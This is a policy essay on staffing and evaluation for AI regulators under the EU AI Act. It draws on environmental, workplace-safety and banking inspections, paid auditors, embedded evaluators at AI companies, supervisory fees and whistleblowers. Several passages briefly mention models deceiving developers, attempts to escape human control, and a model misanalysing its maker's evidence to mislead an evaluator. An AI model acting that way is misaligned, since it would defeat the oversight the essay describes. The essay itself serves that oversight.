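The size of the effect is less certain than it looks, because only eight of the 23 authorities imposed any fines for these violations. A regulator may also start fining mills when it becomes stricter in other ways, so mills could be reacting to the general change rather than to the fines. But it is plausible that a fine affects other companies, because they don't know how strict a regulator is and a neighbour's fine is some of the best information they can get.

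### More inspections, little less pollution

Doubling the number of inspections had disappointing results in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that the researchers ran with the environmental regulator, in which some industrial plants got twice as many inspections as usual. The number rose from about two to four a year per plant, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds and reviews research on development. The regulator used recently retired staff for the extra visits, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the results.

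The inspectors cited the plants for more violations, but the plants' compliance improved only slightly. An agency that reported only inspections and violations would have called this a success. AI authorities could easily make the same mistake if they judge themselves by the number of files they open.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections did little because the experiment required inspectors to choose plants at random. When the regulator made its own choices, it concentrated on the suspected worst polluters. It inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but could visit those it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. The random visits therefore found fewer extreme violators.

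Duflo and colleagues estimated the effect of this choice using a mathematical model of how the regulator picks plants and how plants respond. In their simulations, inspections of plants the regulator picked cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate depends on the model, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct finding that doubling random inspections achieved little.

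This evidence suggests that a bigger agency is not automatically a better one. It is weaker evidence against hiring, because an agency would normally let its new inspectors choose which plants to visit. Even then, if the regulator already visits the worst plants ten times a year, new staff will spend much of their time on plants that are fairly clean, and each additional inspector will achieve less than the last.

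Random inspections worked better in American workplaces than in Indian factories, but the lottery in the federal trial covered only workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, so the regulator had already done much of the targeting before the draw. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. Choosing those with the highest expected number of injuries would have worked nearly as well.

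Good targeting can also partly make up for a shortage of staff. *The road not taken* concludes that limited resources did not critically undermine the US securities regulator's ability to find the more serious misreporting. The regulator's cases involved larger and longer-running misstatements than investors' class actions did. This is consistent with an agency spending its limited time on the worst offenders, but it doesn't show how many smaller offenders got away.

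Research on banks is not unanimous either. Kandrac and Schlusche mention a 2014 study by Agarwal and colleagues that found no relationship between the number of examiners and how lenient regulators were. Ireland's early GDPR cases also suggest that more staff do not necessarily make an agency stricter.

### Powers without people

Comparisons between countries suggest that staff and money matter more than legal powers. Jackson and Roe's *Public and private enforcement of securities laws* (2009) measured securities regulators' staff relative to population and their budgets relative to the size of the economy. Countries with better-resourced regulators had larger stock markets, more trading, more listed companies and more new listings.

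A 2006 study by La Porta and colleagues rated regulators by their formal powers and found that public enforcement made little difference to financial markets. It helped persuade the World Bank to favour private lawsuits. Jackson and Roe largely reversed this result by measuring regulators' staff and budgets instead. They also found that two prominent measures of formal powers did not correlate with each other, which suggests that at least one is a poor measure of strong enforcement. Later studies have also contradicted the 2006 finding, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024).

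The AI Act gives supervisors in all member states much the same powers, so ranking them by formal powers would show hardly any difference between Germany and Malta. If Jackson and Roe are right, enforcement will still vary a great deal with how much each government spends on it.

Jackson and Roe's study has two weaknesses as evidence about compliance. It measures the size of markets, which can grow for many reasons. Cause and effect also probably run in both directions, because a country where many voters own shares is likely to demand a strong regulator and pay for it. Jackson and Roe accept the second problem but had too little data to separate the two effects.

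In *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, Huber and McCarty (2004) use a mathematical model to show that low capacity reduces officials' incentive to do what the law requires, because officials who will probably fail however hard they try have less reason to try. A legislature then gains little by giving them more tasks or powers, which helps explain why governments may leave agencies weak.

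Huber and McCarty also conclude that politicians in this position have little incentive to reform the agency, so it can stay weak for a long time. Their model is about countries whose whole administration is weak, which isn't true of most EU countries. But an agency that is good at regulating telephone networks can still be bad at testing AI. If its first technical cases fail in court, the finance ministry may see that as a reason to give the agency less money.

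Recent work on digital regulators suggests the same. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) collects 409 laws, policies and proposals on online misinformation from around the world. Governments produced 11 of these in 2016 and 71 in 2025, and each new law gives some agency more to do. The paper concludes that such rules work only if institutions have both the legal powers and the capacity to apply them consistently. This conclusion is based on selected cases, including the Digital Services Act, so it is much weaker evidence than a comparison of similar companies under more and less supervision.

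### Breaches that nobody reports

The American mills had to report their own emissions every month, and employees who lied could go to prison, so regulators learned of violations without an inspection. When regulators fined one mill, the others had good reason to believe that they too would be punished for violations the regulators already knew about.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, but nobody has to send an authority monthly figures on how a hiring tool treats women. A rejection caused by bias looks like any other to both the applicant and the employer, so a provider that doesn't look for bias will have none to report.

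A first large fine will probably still get the industry's attention. Companies that sell AI in the EU have lawyers who follow such cases and would hear of a fine in Spain as quickly as one in Germany. Their response will depend on the breach. A fine for missing documents will persuade companies to complete their documents, but to make them test for bias, an authority has to show that it can find bias that a company has hidden or hasn't looked for.

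When violations are hard to see, it is also harder to choose where to inspect. The safety regulator had past injury rates for each workplace, and the regulator in Gujarat had at least a rough idea of which plants were dirty. A new AI authority has complaints, news reports and an EU database of registered systems, but these don't show which tools discriminate. Complaints may even mislead it, because people complain about systems they know about, and many applicants don't know that software ranked them.

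Random examinations would therefore be more useful for AI than they were in Gujarat, at least at first. An authority that can't tell good systems from bad ones loses little by choosing which to examine at random, and it can then estimate how common breaches are. If 30% of 57 randomly chosen systems failed, the true share would probably be between about 18% and 42%. That range is wide, but a government could use it to judge whether the problem is small or large. Without such a baseline, nobody will be able to tell in 2030 whether more inspectors have improved compliance.

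### Software that changes after the inspection

Workplace inspections still had an effect years later, possibly because a guard on a dangerous machine usually stays there after the inspector has left. At the paper mills, the effect of an inspection had mostly disappeared by the second year. The effect of examining an AI system is also likely to be short-lived, because a provider can retrain its hiring tool a month after passing an examination, and the new version may treat applicants differently.

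An examination is less useful when the provider keeps changing the system. If every provider in the worked example released two substantially different versions of each system a year, the same 57 examinations would cover 0.6% of 10,000 versions instead of 1.1% of 5,000 systems. To keep up, the authority would have to repeat its tests with little extra work, perhaps by running the same invented applications through each new version.

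A small agency can also achieve more with each inspection when it supervises software. A safety inspector's visit to a warehouse improves mainly that warehouse, but if an authority makes a provider correct a hiring tool, the correction can reach every employer that uses it within days. One good examination of a widely used product could therefore do more than hundreds of visits to employers, so choosing which products to examine matters even more than choosing which factories to inspect did in Gujarat.

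The findings on banks apply best to the AI Office, which watches a few large companies and can deal with them repeatedly. In the later years of the thrift crisis, there were normally no more than three institutions per supervisor. The AI Office's safety unit has more than one person for each of the about 30 companies it has questioned, so it has plenty of staff by that standard. But bank supervisors knew what a bad loan looked like and had decades of defaults to learn from, while the AI Office has to judge whether a model could do something dangerous that may never have happened before.

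AI authorities would find it hard to repeat the rescue in Texas. The other districts could send 250 people because they already employed people who knew how to examine thrifts, and the rules were the same everywhere. If an AI authority loses its two best testers, it can't count on neighbouring authorities having any to spare.

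## Can outside auditors, shared experts or fees fill the gaps?

An authority that can't hire enough examiners can try to outsource the work. The EU lets private companies check many products at the manufacturer's expense, and the AI Act uses this method for a small group of systems. Experience in other fields suggests that private checks can be honest, but mainly when the company being checked doesn't control the examiner.

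### Auditors who need customers

The provider of an AI system pays the notified body that assesses it and, under Article 43 of the AI Act, chooses which one to hire. Marcelin notes that a notified body must be independent of the system's provider and operator. But notified bodies compete for customers, and one that often fails products may lose business to one that rarely does.

On paper, a notified body can examine a system in some depth. It can see the training data, run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, and audit the provider periodically. For uses such as biometrics, its certificate lasts at most four years.

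Most high-risk systems never go through an assessment by a notified body. According to the Act's recitals, legislators limited the role of these certifiers, at least at first, because they have little experience with AI outside regulated products. Even the maker of a biometric system can skip the outside assessment if it fully applies harmonised standards, so certifiers may get less of this work once the delayed standards are published. They will keep their role in products such as medical devices, where product law often requires an outside assessment anyway.

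### Honest auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where doubling inspections achieved little. Larger polluters there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants.

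Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke. When independent engineers measured again, the figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they reported what their customers wanted.

For about half of the plants, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
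- They paid a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut it the most. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

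The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Random assignment without re-checks might achieve much less, because a lazy auditor could still invent readings.

A similar scheme could help an AI authority cover many more systems. In the earlier example, Germany's Federal Network Agency could examine only 57 of 5,000 systems a year itself. If private auditors examined each system once every five years, they would do 1,000 audits a year. The agency could repeat the main tests in one audit out of ten. At 100 hours each, these checks would take 10,000 hours a year, or about a third of its time for market surveillance. If a full audit took 500 hours at €150 an hour, it would cost the provider €75,000 every five years.

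The EU would have to change the law to do this, since the Act doesn't require outside audits of hiring tools. It would also need an agreed test, because two honest auditors of a hiring tool may measure different things. The engineers in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the two numbers.

### Breast implants and the 737 MAX

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to several hundred thousand women worldwide. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. TÜV Rheinland never inspected the business records or had the implants tested. PIP hid the industrial gel from the auditors, and the fraud came out only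 in 2010, when the French medicines authority inspected the factory after an unusual number of implants ruptured.

The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. The court held that a notified body has no general duty to arrive unannounced, test devices or read business records, although it must act on signs that a device may not comply. EU law on medical devices now requires an unannounced audit at least every five years. The AI Act's certification procedure has no such requirement, so a provider could show an auditor a carefully prepared version of its system.

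In the US, the aviation regulator went further and let Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft found that some of these employees had known of safety problems and had not told the regulator. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

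Delegation was reasonable in principle, because Boeing had far more engineers than the regulator and they knew the aircraft better. But the regulator's own engineers did not understand the new software well enough to realize they should examine it themselves. In December 2020, Congress gave the regulator more control over who acts on its behalf. An AI authority could make the same mistake if it leaves all technical work to auditors, because officials who never test a system will find it hard to judge the quality of an audit.

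### Evaluators inside AI companies

The people with the skills to assess the most advanced models often work at small research organisations that test models for the companies. Until recently they mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this because it would do some of the work, but the argument is sound.

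METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried a more limited form of access in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

In October, Anthropic went further and announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in set categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a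 redaction was justified.

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, published five days later, was still done under older, weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

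In November, METR published a much deeper study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For a companion review, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October.

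When a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in the November study, Anthropic refused to provide the full report or the missing information. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the material was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White acknowledged that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

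### OpenAI's narrower terms

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. The nonprofit lab Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees properly and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet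 and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

The terms for METR look better than that criticism suggests. METR will study bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within that run, according to the plan quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo has the largest team whose size is public, with six people for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026).

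| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluators see | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Free contact only with staff OpenAI has approved | Not specified |
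| What the company can redact | Set categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | None known | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff say | No results on internal-only models |

In every case, the company decides whether to give evaluators access and what they may see. Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over publication because they feared exposing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The ban on publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models is especially problematic for supervisors, because the AI Act's duties may not cover those models.

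### What could a regulator rely on?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges is right that Anthropic can take away METR's authority. METR acknowledges the social ties and shares a research centre with some AI company staff, an arrangement that an accounting firm would probably not accept for an audit team.

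But METR has published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After an earlier review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its published report to reflect the changes they had discussed. An outside reviewer can therefore improve what a company tells the public, even without formal power.

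A more basic difficulty is that auditors may have little to audit. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Giving auditors good access doesn't solve either problem. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, also stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

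The AI Office can use an embedded evaluator's report to decide what to ask a company, but it shouldn't treat a favourable report as proof of compliance. If METR writes that important evidence is missing from the public version, the AI Office can demand it under Article 91, which a parliamentary committee in London can't do. The office would have to show that it needs the evidence to check compliance with the Act, and to keep trade secrets confidential.

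The Commission could also appoint such evaluators itself under Article 92. A team from METR or Apollo could then do the same work under a public mandate, and the company would no longer choose its examiners or edit their report, much as factory owners in Gujarat lost control of their auditors. The Commission would have to pay the evaluators and exclude anyone who had recently worked for the company, which could be difficult in such a small field.

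### Sharing experts across Europe

The scientific panel gives the AI Office and national authorities another way to borrow expertise. The Commission planned for up to 60 independent experts and invited applications in 2025. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The AI Office can then start an evaluation, but doesn't have to.

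The experts have no direct access to company records, though they can ask the Commission to request information for them. Their alerts will therefore tend to rely on published research or on tests of models that anyone can use. There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert about any model.

National authorities can also call on the panel, and the German government's March 2026 bill provided for almost all of the country's AI supervisors to do so. Authorities may have to pay for the advice. Panel members can help an authority design a test or judge a company's defence, but they have other jobs and are unlikely to spend 500 hours on one hiring tool.

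Article 84 requires the Commission to designate at least one testing support structure, which can test AI systems for national authorities and give them technical advice. A small country could send a hiring tool there instead of building its own laboratory. There is no public sign that such a structure has tested a system for an authority yet. Since 2023, the EU has funded large facilities for testing AI in health, farming, manufacturing and cities, but they mainly serve companies testing their own products.

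Authorities in several countries can also investigate together, with the AI Office coordinating, if a type of high-risk system presents a serious risk in at least two of them. They have had little reason to, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. Europe's product safety authorities already do something similar through a programme the Commission pays for, in which they collect samples of toys, chargers and other products and have a shared laboratory test them. This approach would suit AI even better, because a test written in one country can be run on the same software in another.

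Germany's coordination centre is the closest national equivalent, but only four posts are planned. If five states wanted help with a technical case at the same time, at least one would have to wait.

Shared teams are probably the best remedy for small countries, because most need a specialist in, say, medical imaging only a few times a year. Each country still needs someone on its own staff who can recognise a technical problem and ask the right question. The main danger is that governments will all rely on the shared team without funding enough people for it.

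### Charging the industry

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that supervising AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments struggle to provide. One answer is to charge the industry an annual supervisory fee, which the AI Act does not require.

Banks pay for their own supervision. The European Central Bank charged them roughly €650 million in fees for 2023, and the hundred or so largest banks bore most of that. In Germany, financial firms fund BaFin through a levy, which the constitutional court upheld in 2009. BaFin can therefore pay for its AI work from the levy, while the Network Agency has to compete for tax money every year.

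The Digital Services Act applies the same idea to very large platforms and search engines. The Commission divides its supervision costs among them, mainly by number of users, and caps each fee at 0.05% of worldwide annual profit. The first round of fees totaled about €45 million. Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 the EU General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees because the Commission had used the wrong legal form to set out its method for counting users. The court accepted the fee itself and gave the Commission up to twelve months to correct the procedure, so a properly drafted law could avoid this problem for a future AI fee.

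The profit cap would be a bigger mistake for AI. A company that spends more on computing than it earns makes no profit, so it would pay nothing, however dangerous its models are. A fee on turnover would work better:

fee = turnover × rate = €30 billion × 0.05% = €15 million a year

That amount, from one company, is nearly a third of the AI Office's €46.5 million in funding. National authorities would need much smaller sums. If the providers of 5,000 AI systems shared the Network Agency's ongoing AI costs of €12.5 million, they would pay €2,500 a year per system. Even that could annoy a start-up with few customers, so a government might exempt small firms and charge the rest more.

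Fees can make a supervisor dependent on the companies it watches. Washington Mutual, an American savings bank that failed in 2008, provided 12% to 15% of its supervisor's revenue. A US Senate inquiry found that the supervisor recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years without forcing it to fix them. The bank could have switched to another regulator and taken its fees with it. An EU-wide fee for model providers would carry less of this risk because the Commission is their only supervisor for these rules. The Commission could also set the fee so that it didn't depend on the outcome of any case.

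More money would pay for tests, lawyers and outside experts almost at once. It would help less with recruitment at the AI Office unless the EU also relaxed its pay scales and nationality rules.

### One press release, 210 inspections

Authorities can also increase the effect of each case by publicizing it. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount, usually $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared what happened after penalties just above and just below that amount.

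A press release about an employer's fine led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimates that the regulator would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same effect. The comparison is convincing because an employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but the regulator publicised only the larger fine.

The effect may not be the same size for AI. Local newspapers picked up the press releases, and part of the pressure on employers seems to have come from their workers. Job applicants can't put the same pressure on a software company they have never heard of, but its customers can. A personnel manager who reads that a regulator has found a tool biased against women will want to know whether the tool their own company uses has the same fault, and competing providers will expect to be asked.

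Publicising a finding costs an authority little, but the finding must be strong enough to survive a legal challenge. If an authority names a company and a court later clears it, the company may already have lost customers. National law also limits how early an authority may name a company. A sensible compromise would be to publish every final decision with enough technical detail for other providers to run the same test on their own products.

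### Tips from outside and inside

A good complaint can save an authority far more time than it takes to handle. A campaign group could submit 200 pairs of job applications, identical except for a career break, to a hiring tool and give the authority the results. The authority would still have to repeat the test, but it would know where to look. Groups such as noyb have done similar work under data protection law for years.

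Employees see things that no outsider can test for, such as a warning that managers ignored. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, and the US securities regulator exposed 7%. Employees exposed a much larger share of cases in healthcare than elsewhere; whistleblowers in that industry can claim part of the money the government recovers.

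The EU protects AI whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. Its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and people can contact the AI Office anonymously through an encrypted channel. The directive should help an engineer in Paris more than one in San Francisco, because retaliation by an American employer is mainly a matter for American law. Staff at leading AI companies may also own shares worth millions, which gives them a strong reason to stay quiet. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties. If the EU paid 10%, a whistleblower would receive €90 million from a €900 million fine on a model provider. That would be more than enough to outweigh shares worth millions, but such large rewards would also attract many weak tips.

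### Using AI to supervise AI

Supervisors can use AI to do more with the staff they have. An AI agent can sort complaints, check documents, write the code for a paired test of a hiring tool, and rerun the test whenever the provider releases a new version. If such tools cut an examination from 500 hours to 250, the Network Agency could examine 114 systems a year instead of 57.

Agencies will lose some of what they gain from AI tools because companies have the same tools and can use them to produce thousands of pages of polished documentation. Officials will also have to explain in court how they reached a finding, and saying that an AI model flagged the problem won't persuade a judge.

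Supervisors of frontier models also depend on the companies they supervise for the best tools. Bot Mutiny reported that METR used free access to Anthropic's models for much of the data analysis in its November study of Anthropic. This was practical, and METR disclosed it. But a model could, by accident or otherwise, analyze its maker's evidence incorrectly and mislead the evaluator. A regulator should run important analyses with models from at least two companies and have people check a sample by hand, which again requires staff who can recognize a correct answer.
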